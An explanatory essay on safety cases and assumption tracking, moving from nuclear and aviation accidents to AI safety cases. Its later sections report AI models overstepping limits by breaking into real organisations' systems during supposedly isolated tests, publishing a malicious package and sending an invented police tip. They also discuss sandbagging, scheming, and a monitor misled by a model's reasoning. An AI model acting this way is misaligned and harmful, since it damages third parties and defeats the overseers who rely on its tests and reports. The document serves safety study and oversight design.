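The first row would have caught the problem at Columbia, where the amount measured in mid-2016 was above the 3.3 kg threshold.

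Leveson wants the response settled in advance because people tend to explain away bad news. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, which released a deadly gas in 1984, shows what can happen otherwise. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give early warning that the tank was heating up.

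Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by asking only whether each could fail during the system's life. This avoids false precision about probabilities but excludes few assumptions, because nearly any could fail. Leveson accepts that one can treat some possibilities, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, as impossible for practical purposes, which is itself a judgment about likelihood. In practice, the choice depends mostly on the severity of the hazard.

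### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard accounts for the lack of a human operator to deal with faults. That lack is a good reason for the standard to ask for evidence from the field.

According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), a safety performance indicator under ANSI/UL 4600 is a measurement with a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. A manufacturer's count of hard-braking events doesn't qualify unless it has a threshold and is tied to a claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) states that the claim is false once the measurement crosses the threshold. Part of the manufacturer's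 safety case has then failed, so it isn't enough to note a worrying trend.

Field data can disprove a claim that a failure is rare much faster than they can support it. Leveson reports that Boeing had estimated that a certain battery failure on the 787 airliner would occur once in 10 million flight hours, and that two occurred in the first 52,000 hours. If failures were random and the estimate were right, the chance of even one in that time would have been about 1 in 190, and the chance of two about 1 in 74,000. The first failure alone was therefore a strong reason to doubt the estimate. Supporting the estimate with 95% confidence would have required about 30 million flight hours without a failure.

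However, an indicator tests only the claim it measures. Columbia's monthly liquid samples would have met the definition because they had both a threshold and a claim, but they missed the solid uranium.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's updated approach to safety cases, engineers must search for problems of this kind while they write the case. These problems are called defeaters, which are reasons that part of the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the samples cannot detect solids. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bucket of sludge that is half uranium.

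The main way to expose defeaters is to require that each step of the argument be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. If they don't, there is a gap that the author must fill or acknowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking a gap during early design with a side claim that something is missing, which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

They also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is:

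(P(evidence | claim true) − P(evidence | claim false)) ÷ (P(evidence | claim true) + P(evidence | claim false))

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In an example with invented probabilities, the claim is that a scrubber contains little uranium. Low liquid samples might be 98% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if the scrubber is full of solid uranium, which gives a score of 0.04. A light load at the clean-out might be 95% likely if the claim is true and 5% likely if it is false, which gives 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. With either method, the author has to ask what the samples would show if the scrubber were full. Asking that at Columbia would have been enough to show that the samples were weak evidence.

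In a finished case, the authors have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This leaves a lot to judgment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that evaluators set accepted doubts aside when weighing the rest of the evidence, and that the method gives no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

The search for defeaters has little structure, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025), which sorts real defeaters into seven broad categories to guide it. A checklist of this sort should help teams find familiar problems, but probably not new ones. Teams can also search together. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) held a series of workshops to identify defeaters.

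### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the bias is a natural concern. They consider outside reviewers a good defense, but note that reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly toward the end. They propose making doubt part of every step, through defeaters and the measure above. They also suggest writing a "countercase", a full argument that the system is *not* safe, which comes close to what Leveson asks for. In the later paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) name complacency and confirmation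 bias as the main hazards of assurance. SCSC likewise recommends that people challenge a GSN argument while they write, approve and maintain it.

However, the bias arguably affects every method. Leveson warns that it can influence which indicators engineers choose and how they react to them. An engineer who is sure that a scrubber is clean may omit uranium from the hazard analysis as easily as from the safety case.

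These replies show that a safety case need not be one-sided, but they don't fully answer the charge, which is partly about incentives. An author who needs approval can list a dozen weak defeaters, refute them all and produce a case that appears to have been tested more skeptically than it was. The search for defeaters is more convincing when someone with nothing to gain from approval does it. Leveson similarly suggests that an independent organization may need to monitor leading indicators because project managers face conflicting pressures.

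### Evidence that the methods work

There is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, and not much more about those of the other methods. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway observe that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards for it work, or even what "work" would mean.

Some researchers have proposed techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. They tested twelve of them by reproducing the published examples and then altering the safety cases. For every technique whose examples they could reproduce, at least one alteration led to an unrealistic result.

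Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan over time can't prove that assumption-based planning works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, and by that standard they call it a success. This is a weak test, since planners may find a method useful only because it makes them feel thorough.

The best result for leading indicators comes from a drinking-water plant, where researchers tried a method based on Leveson's hazard analysis. Leveson reports that the method produced 43 warning signs, of which the plant was already using 6. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The trial doesn't show whether any of the signs prevented an accident. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, without unreasonable effort,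 but calls this experience anecdotal.

Accident history gives better evidence about where engineers should look. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They trace every failure to the earlier step of setting those requirements, which involves assumptions about pilots, weather and sensors, and cite the 737 MAX as an example. Similarly, no criticality accident on record has been traced to an analyst's faulty calculation.

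Accidents are too rare for researchers to compare methods by counting accidents. A more practical experiment would be to plant false assumptions in several safety cases and give the cases to two groups of reviewers, only one of which uses the method being tested. The researchers could then count how many of the planted assumptions each group finds. This would test only for problems the researchers had thought of, but it would still be better evidence than users' opinions.

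### No list of assumptions is provably complete

An engineer who adds "this list is complete" to a list of assumptions is adding another assumption. Evidence that the list is complete, such as a thorough hazard analysis, depends on further assumptions, including that the analysts understood the plant and that their method covers every kind of hazard. Graydon and Holloway describe a similar problem, that an author could always replace an item of evidence with a further argument. They note that the law deals with this through practical, field-specific rules, and they look for something similar for safety.

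Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard for when to stop looking for doubts about a safety case. Its writers must have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. But their judgment of whether any doubt remains depends on what they can imagine. The Westinghouse engineers who believed that uranium would dissolve could have met this standard in good faith.

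Counting resolved doubts can also mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of doubts, or "defeaters", a team has resolved and the total it has found. A team that resolves 38 out of 40 scores lower than a team that finds only three and resolves them all, even though the second team may not have looked very hard.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many assumptions they have both missed, much as biologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 30 assumptions, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the assumptions, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four are missing. This estimate is usually too low, because some assumptions are harder to notice than others and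 both teams tend to miss the same ones.

The most useful protection against an unlisted assumption is a measurement that doesn't depend on the list. Weighing the uranium that comes out of a scrubber reveals a build-up whether the cause is a missing filter, an insoluble compound or something nobody has thought of. Dewar accepts that planners can't identify every way a plan might fail. Some hedging actions, such as having a crew ready for an unplanned clean-out, are also useful whichever assumption turns out to be false.

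## What safety cases for AI systems assume

An AI model learns its behavior from data during training, so its developers have no design document that lists its abilities. They find out what it can do by testing it. Many of their safeguards are therefore rules about when to test a model and what to do with the results, and their safety cases depend heavily on the same tests.

### Administrative safeguards for AI

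Some AI safeguards are engineered controls, such as classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and automatically block dangerous ones. The safeguards in this table are administrative controls because they work only if people follow a rule.

| Safeguard | Example of a rule | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation schedule | Test for dangerous abilities before release and at set intervals afterwards | Nothing important changes between tests |
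| Capability threshold | Add protections once a model reaches a certain score | The score reflects what the model can do |
| Access rule | Only approved testers may use a model without its classifiers | The testers' computers are as isolated as everyone thinks |
| Limit on use | The model may write software but not install it | The model's tools and permissions stay the same |
| Human review | An engineer approves each change the model proposes | The engineer has the time and skill to notice a bad one |

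Four broader assumptions lie behind most of these rules:

- **Tests reveal what a model can do.** They may not if the test tasks are a poor match for the real ones, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.
- **The tested system matches the deployed one.** A developer may test a model by itself and then release it with a memory and a web browser.
- **The setting and tools stay as described.** A model that could only read files last month may be able to change them now.
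- **The model behaves the same way when tested and when used.** Nuclear plants don't have this problem, because uranium weighs the same whether or not anyone is checking.

Suppose a company tests a model every six months, and the model scores below the threshold for extra protection. A month later an engineer connects it to the company's email. Everyone has followed the testing schedule, but the score is for a system the company no longer uses.

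### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that:

1. to cause severe harm, such a model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is operating, and the stealth of a highly skilled human;
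2. tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

This is an "inability" argument. Its attraction is that DeepMind didn't have to prove anything about the model's goals, which would be much harder.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out its own account of how the model could cause severe harm and wrote three countercases against the most important parts of the argument.

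They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and some of its weak points, but they also found serious gaps.

### An undefined system in an undefined setting

The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. They diagrammed a realistic system with 11 components, including the people who assign and check the work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. This matters because a model that shows little awareness of its setting in a test can learn about it once deployed, from its instructions, its memory and the documents it reads.

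The setting was just as vague. DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so the possible harm is very different between the two.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. In another paper, it left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

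### The premise about stealth

DeepMind reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause such harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

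The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers' own definition requires.

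Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's premise was about people who intend harm and have to hide it. But if ordinary oversight can miss an honest mistake on the scale of CrowdStrike's, hiding deliberate harm might not take exceptional skill. The premise therefore needed much more than a paragraph of support.

The comparison between models and employees is also doubtful. An AI model works faster than a person and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Many copies can run at once, all with the same faults. In DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

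DeepMind's case is partly a "control" argument because its premise relies on oversight. Such an argument depends on safeguards to stop a model that might attempt harm, so it needs evidence that the safeguards work, but DeepMind barely described them.

### What the tests could show

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tasks. They found weak support for the claim that mattered, that the model lacked the tested abilities in real use. They did not publish numerical scores for the strength of this evidence because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

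The argument resembles double contingency, since a model would need two separate abilities to cause severe harm. But DeepMind tested for both abilities by observing the model's behavior, and the reviewers found no measures against sandbagging. If the model deliberately underperformed, both results could be wrong for the same reason.

The awareness tests recorded only whether the model acted on knowledge of its situation, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge from one that had it and didn't use it. The argument that a model has no reason to hold back if it doesn't know it is in a test is circular, because it relies on those tests being right.

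### When the case stops being valid

DeepMind did set a time limit on the case, which covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers thought this limit too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. Four months also left little time for scrutiny, since the reviewers' own work took three.

They were more worried that DeepMind would spend those months making its models more capable. Developers work to improve planning, awareness of the setting and understanding of what other people are thinking because these abilities make a model more useful. DeepMind had argued that the model was safe because it lacked some of these abilities. Engineers at a fuel plant, by contrast, are not usually trying to increase the amount of uranium that collects in the scrubber.

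The reviewers advise developers to include three things in a safety case:

- **Validity boundaries:** the model version, the setting and the levels of capability outside which the case no longer holds.
- **Re-evaluation triggers:** events or measurements, named in advance, that require a new review of the argument. Examples are a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.
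- **Monitoring:** a way to collect unusual behavior, near misses and changes in test scores, and to use them to update the list of hazards.

DeepMind's safety case might be limited to Gemini 2.5 Pro when only DeepMind's own engineers use it, the model has no permission to change live Google services, and it scores below a stated level on the stealth tests. An engineer who wanted to grant that permission could then see that the safety case would no longer apply.

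### DeepMind's side

DeepMind had little part in the review. It clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own argument, including that economic pressure might weaken oversight. It considered them important but expected the case to hold in the near future.

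DeepMind may never have meant the safety case to justify a release. It cited the case in the document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The reviewers could not determine which use DeepMind intended, and applied the standards for a real deployment decision. Some of their criticisms are therefore harsh, such as the complaint that DeepMind had not published a hazard log, which a research paper doesn't need. The weak premise about stealth is a problem either way, because other developers may copy the argument.

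### Assumptions in developers' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets capability thresholds and commits to a response when a model reaches them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

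Under the benchmark, a developer should pair each level of risk with a required level of protection and justify the pairing with an analysis of how harm could happen. That justification is equivalent to a control's basis, so a reader would expect to find the assumptions there. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A developer that adopted the best practices of all 12 developers would still score only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for governance. Developers can copy better governance from other industries, but some of the risk analysis may depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

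Two of the weakest areas involve assumptions. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They in effect assume that their existing categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, cover everything serious. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them, as DeepMind did in its safety case.

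These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for any commitment, whatever its quality. A company with a thin framework could still be testing carefully, but outsiders can't check which assumptions it relies on.

### Two critiques from safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI developers draw the boundaries of their systems too narrowly and lack theories that would justify confidence in how a model will behave. They also doubt that anyone can establish very low failure rates just by testing a system from the outside. Barrett and colleagues apply this to DeepMind's safety case, and put the usual target for systems that can cause severe harm at around one failure in a billion.

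Simple arithmetic supports them. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

3 ÷ *n*

A thousand tests without a failure show only that the system fails less than about once in 330 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

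If a model fails the same hard task a thousand times, it probably can't do that task, so a developer can support that inability claim without running a billion attempts. The failures don't establish that the model would also fail at a different task, with better tools, in a real company.

The other critique is about timing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries but left out much of what makes it work. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Most AI safety cases are arguments for releasing a model that already exists.

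Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published AI safety case template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template has no step that explains why the evidence supports the claim. An author who leaves out that step never has to consider the assumptions behind it.

A safety case based only on tests of the finished model would leave out faults in how it was trained. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in April 2026. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to bad behavior later.

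The comparison with engines is limited because engineers choose the shape of a fan blade and can calculate its strength, but nobody chooses a model's individual behaviors in this way. For some claims, tests may be the best evidence available. Developers can still record how they trained a model, which faults they found and what they did about them.

These sources agree partly because some share authors and all judge AI developers by the practices of older industries. Bloomfield co-wrote both the review of DeepMind's case and one of the critiques, and Henry Papadatos worked on both the review and the scoring of frameworks. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

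### Anthropic's isolated tests were online

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had relied on a false assumption. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access.

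The environments were in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew about it. In a few runs, the models left the exercise and broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic had run the models without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what they could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The assumption that the environment was isolated therefore also justified removing another protection, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots had justified a less protective design.

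By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, which involved seven runs and four different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
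- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The false assumption therefore lasted about six months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

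Before then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. In July it searched 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search also missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

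The statement "no internet access" served the same function as Westinghouse's statements about its scrubber. Anthropic wrote it as a description of the test, and nobody was responsible for checking it. After the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the runs in real time.

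It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This turns an assumption into a rule, which still prohibits access if the network connection is open by mistake. However, the rule is an administrative control with the model as the operator, so it works only if the model complies.

### Misaligned behavior in the same incidents

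Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its fuller assessment of September 9, and judged that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behavior: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly even when this could cause harm.

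Anthropic reached this view partly by editing the evidence in the transcripts and restarting the models partway through. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In July's account, the research model had stopped by itself, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

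Anthropic is probably right that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but isolation would only have hidden the behavior. In a separate incident reported in August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. A more careful model could have found the same open connection in Anthropic's tests and not used it.

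Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved using only the permitted systems. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results mean for real systems. A test can't easily show whether a model behaves the same way outside tests.

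These findings come mostly from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its transcripts and staff so that METR can examine the incidents.

### Relying on what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Anthropic relied on this text in its July explanation, and later conceded that it should not have used the text to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

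One of Anthropic's monitoring programs had the same weakness. The company tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. They caught all but the one involving Claude Mythos 5, where the monitor accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. The check relied on the assumption it was supposed to test, like the plants that rechecked criticality calculations with the same faulty data. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties overseers depend on are weakening, and that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what a model is doing.

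### A limit followed and a false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic reported further cases from its internal evaluations and everyday use. It considered them much less serious than the break-ins, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages, with instructions not to do things like log in or share personal information. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a tip about a sighting it had invented, leaving the name and contact details blank. The instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, so the model could send a false tip without violating them. Whoever wrote them had apparently assumed that filling in a form during a sample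 task wouldn't affect anyone.

The model sent the tip on July 18, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days later.

In another evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Adding "do not submit" to the written limits would therefore not have been enough by itself.

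Anthropic responded with a stronger control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In the company's tests, its automatic blocking tools stopped every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

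## Applying assumption tracing to AI systems that change

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an AI safety case up to date when a company connects a new tool or switches to a newer model. All of them depend on knowing which assumptions a change affects.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for the most capable AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a partly automated system that links each claim to the current state of the AI and to safety performance indicators. For example, a company might claim that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and link that claim to the model's score on hacking exercises. If a new version scored above a set threshold, the software would mark the claim for review, along with every claim that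 depends on it. This would automate the tracing that Kelly and McDermid did by hand for reactor equipment.

The software can follow only the links that someone has entered. An unstated assumption has no link, so nothing happens when it fails.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and wrote reusable outlines for AI safety cases, including one for systems that keep changing. The main claim in that outline is that the system remains acceptably safe after a named update. To support it, the developer shows that:

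- it made the update under a formal change procedure;
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, in the statistical sense;
- continuing measurements stay within limits the developer set in advance.

Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions, so an engineer can see when a reassuring test result came from last month's model.

The comparison with the old version is weaker than it looks, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Lee and colleagues' own case study, which doesn't involve an update, shows how small these tests can be. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 made-up bids, the AI and a human reviewer gave inconsistent decisions 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans, a difference of less than half a bid. On a test this size, a later version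 could raise the number of inconsistent decisions from 6 to 14 without the difference being statistically significant.

Small losses also add up. If each update raises the failure rate by 5%, too little for the test to detect, ten updates raise it by 63%. A developer can avoid this by comparing every version with the first one it approved, and by deciding beforehand how much worse than that one a version may be.

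### A coding agent at a robot company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed worked example. Four people spent 12 weeks on a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write and edit software.

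The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, but it didn't transfer. DeepMind had assumed its own oversight of the model, which customers don't get when they buy it. The harm thresholds also differed. DeepMind's reviewers had taken "severe" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp would not accept a loss above $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers a list of the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as makers of safety-critical components already do in other industries.

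The team's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They divide this allowance among three sources of harm:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (the agent's mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

They acknowledge that they have not derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything.

The claim applies to a stated configuration, which consists of the model version, its permissions, and the "scaffold" (the software that connects the model to its tools). If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until the team repeats the tests and the agent passes. The three-month limit therefore doesn't assume that the configuration will stay the same for three months.

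This is a good rule because the restriction comes first and imposes little burden. RobotCorp doesn't have to show that the update is dangerous before acting, just as the contractor makes a nuclear facility safe before investigating a possible error.

Barrett and colleagues also removed DeepMind's assumption that oversight good enough for human employees would be good enough for an AI. They withdrew it because it involved no measurable quantity, so no result could count against it. They replaced it with the testable claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a set share of the harmful changes that testers plant in the code. The testers must assume an attacker who writes code as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the review process and can spread an attack over many small changes.

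The example also shows what a configuration rule does not cover. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often rent a model from a supplier who can update it without notice. If that happened, nobody at RobotCorp would know that the configuration had changed. Employees may also behave differently after months of working with the agent, and the team found no way to rule this out. Finally, suspending the agent does not affect code already in customers' robots, so RobotCorp would have to audit the shipped software and perhaps recall it.

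Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the case is unfinished. They have gathered none of the evidence for the new controls, and they changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for work on the controls. They also designed tests of whether the manager who approves the case understands it. In one, an expert describes a model update partway through the three months, and the manager has to predict which claims it weakens. Nobody has taken these tests yet, but this one seems well worth trying, because a manager who can't answer would not know when to withdraw the approval.

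### An illustrative assumption register

The following example register covers an invented coding agent that changes a company's billing software. The agent can read the code and run tests on an isolated computer, and one engineer approves each change.

| Assumption | Control that depends on it | Check | Owner | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test computer has no route to the internet | The agent runs tests there unsupervised | Try to reach an outside address before each session | Infrastructure manager | A connection succeeds, or someone requests a new tool | Stop unsupervised runs |
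| Reviewers catch at least 90% of serious faults | One engineer approves each change | Plant 50 faulty changes a month | Head of engineering | Reviewers catch fewer than 45, or the model or tools change | Require two reviewers and limit the number of changes |
| The agent can't hide a working back door in the code | Routine changes skip the security specialists | Ask the agent to hide one, 100 times | Security manager | More than two attempts succeed, or the model or tools change | Send every change to the specialists |
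| The agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work | The company relies on the back-door test | Disguise some tests as real work and compare the results | Outside evaluator | The results differ by more than an agreed margin, or the model changes | Ignore the back-door result and send every change to the specialists |

The company then gives the agent a web browser so it can read technical documentation, and later replaces the model with a stronger one.

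| Assumption | With the browser | With the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the internet | False immediately | Still true as far as the check can tell |
| Reviewers catch 90% of faults | Unknown, because a malicious webpage could lead the agent to add new kinds of fault | Probably false, because the faults are subtler and there is more code to read |
| The agent can't hide a back door | Unknown, because it can now look up methods | Unknown until the company repeats the test |
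| Same behavior in tests and real work | Probably unchanged | Unknown, and hard to find out |

The browser is the easier change to handle because one of the isolation entry's two triggers, the request for a new tool, comes before anyone installs the browser. A register that relied only on the other trigger, the connection test, would be much weaker, since the engineer who installed the browser would probably switch off a test that now failed every morning.

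With the stronger model, reviewers may keep passing the checks while missing the model's subtler faults. They might catch 47 of the 50 planted faults because those are the kind the old model used to make. The planted faults have to become subtler as the model's own faults do. The sample is also small, so if reviewers catch 45 of 50 (90%), their true detection rate could be as low as about 79%.

The last two entries are also linked. If the agent behaves differently when someone is testing it, its failure to hide a back door in a test shows very little. The entry for the back-door test should therefore name the assumption about behavior, so that if that assumption fails, the security manager knows to re-examine the back-door test too.

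### How often to test

A testing schedule also rests on an assumption, about how fast the model is improving. If capability grows by doubling at a steady rate, then:

Months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current capability)

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for extra protection is four times the current capability, or two doublings away. If capability doubles every 4 months, it reaches the threshold in 8 months. If it doubles every 2.5 months, it gets there in 5, which is less than the six months between the company's tests.

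| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the threshold | Month 8 | Month 5 |
| Capability at the six-month test | 71% of the threshold | 132% of the threshold |
| Highest score that makes it safe to wait another six months | 35% of the threshold | 19% of the threshold |

At the slower growth rate, the six-month test gives two months' warning, which is enough if the company acts on the result. At the faster rate, the model has been over the threshold for a month by the time the company tests it. The company has followed its schedule, but the tests are too infrequent, as the yearly clean-outs of the Columbia scrubber probably were.

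The last row of the table shows how to fix this without more frequent tests. The model is now at 25% of the threshold. That is below 35%, so waiting is safe if the slower rate is right, but it is above 19%, so the company should already be adding protection if the faster rate is right.

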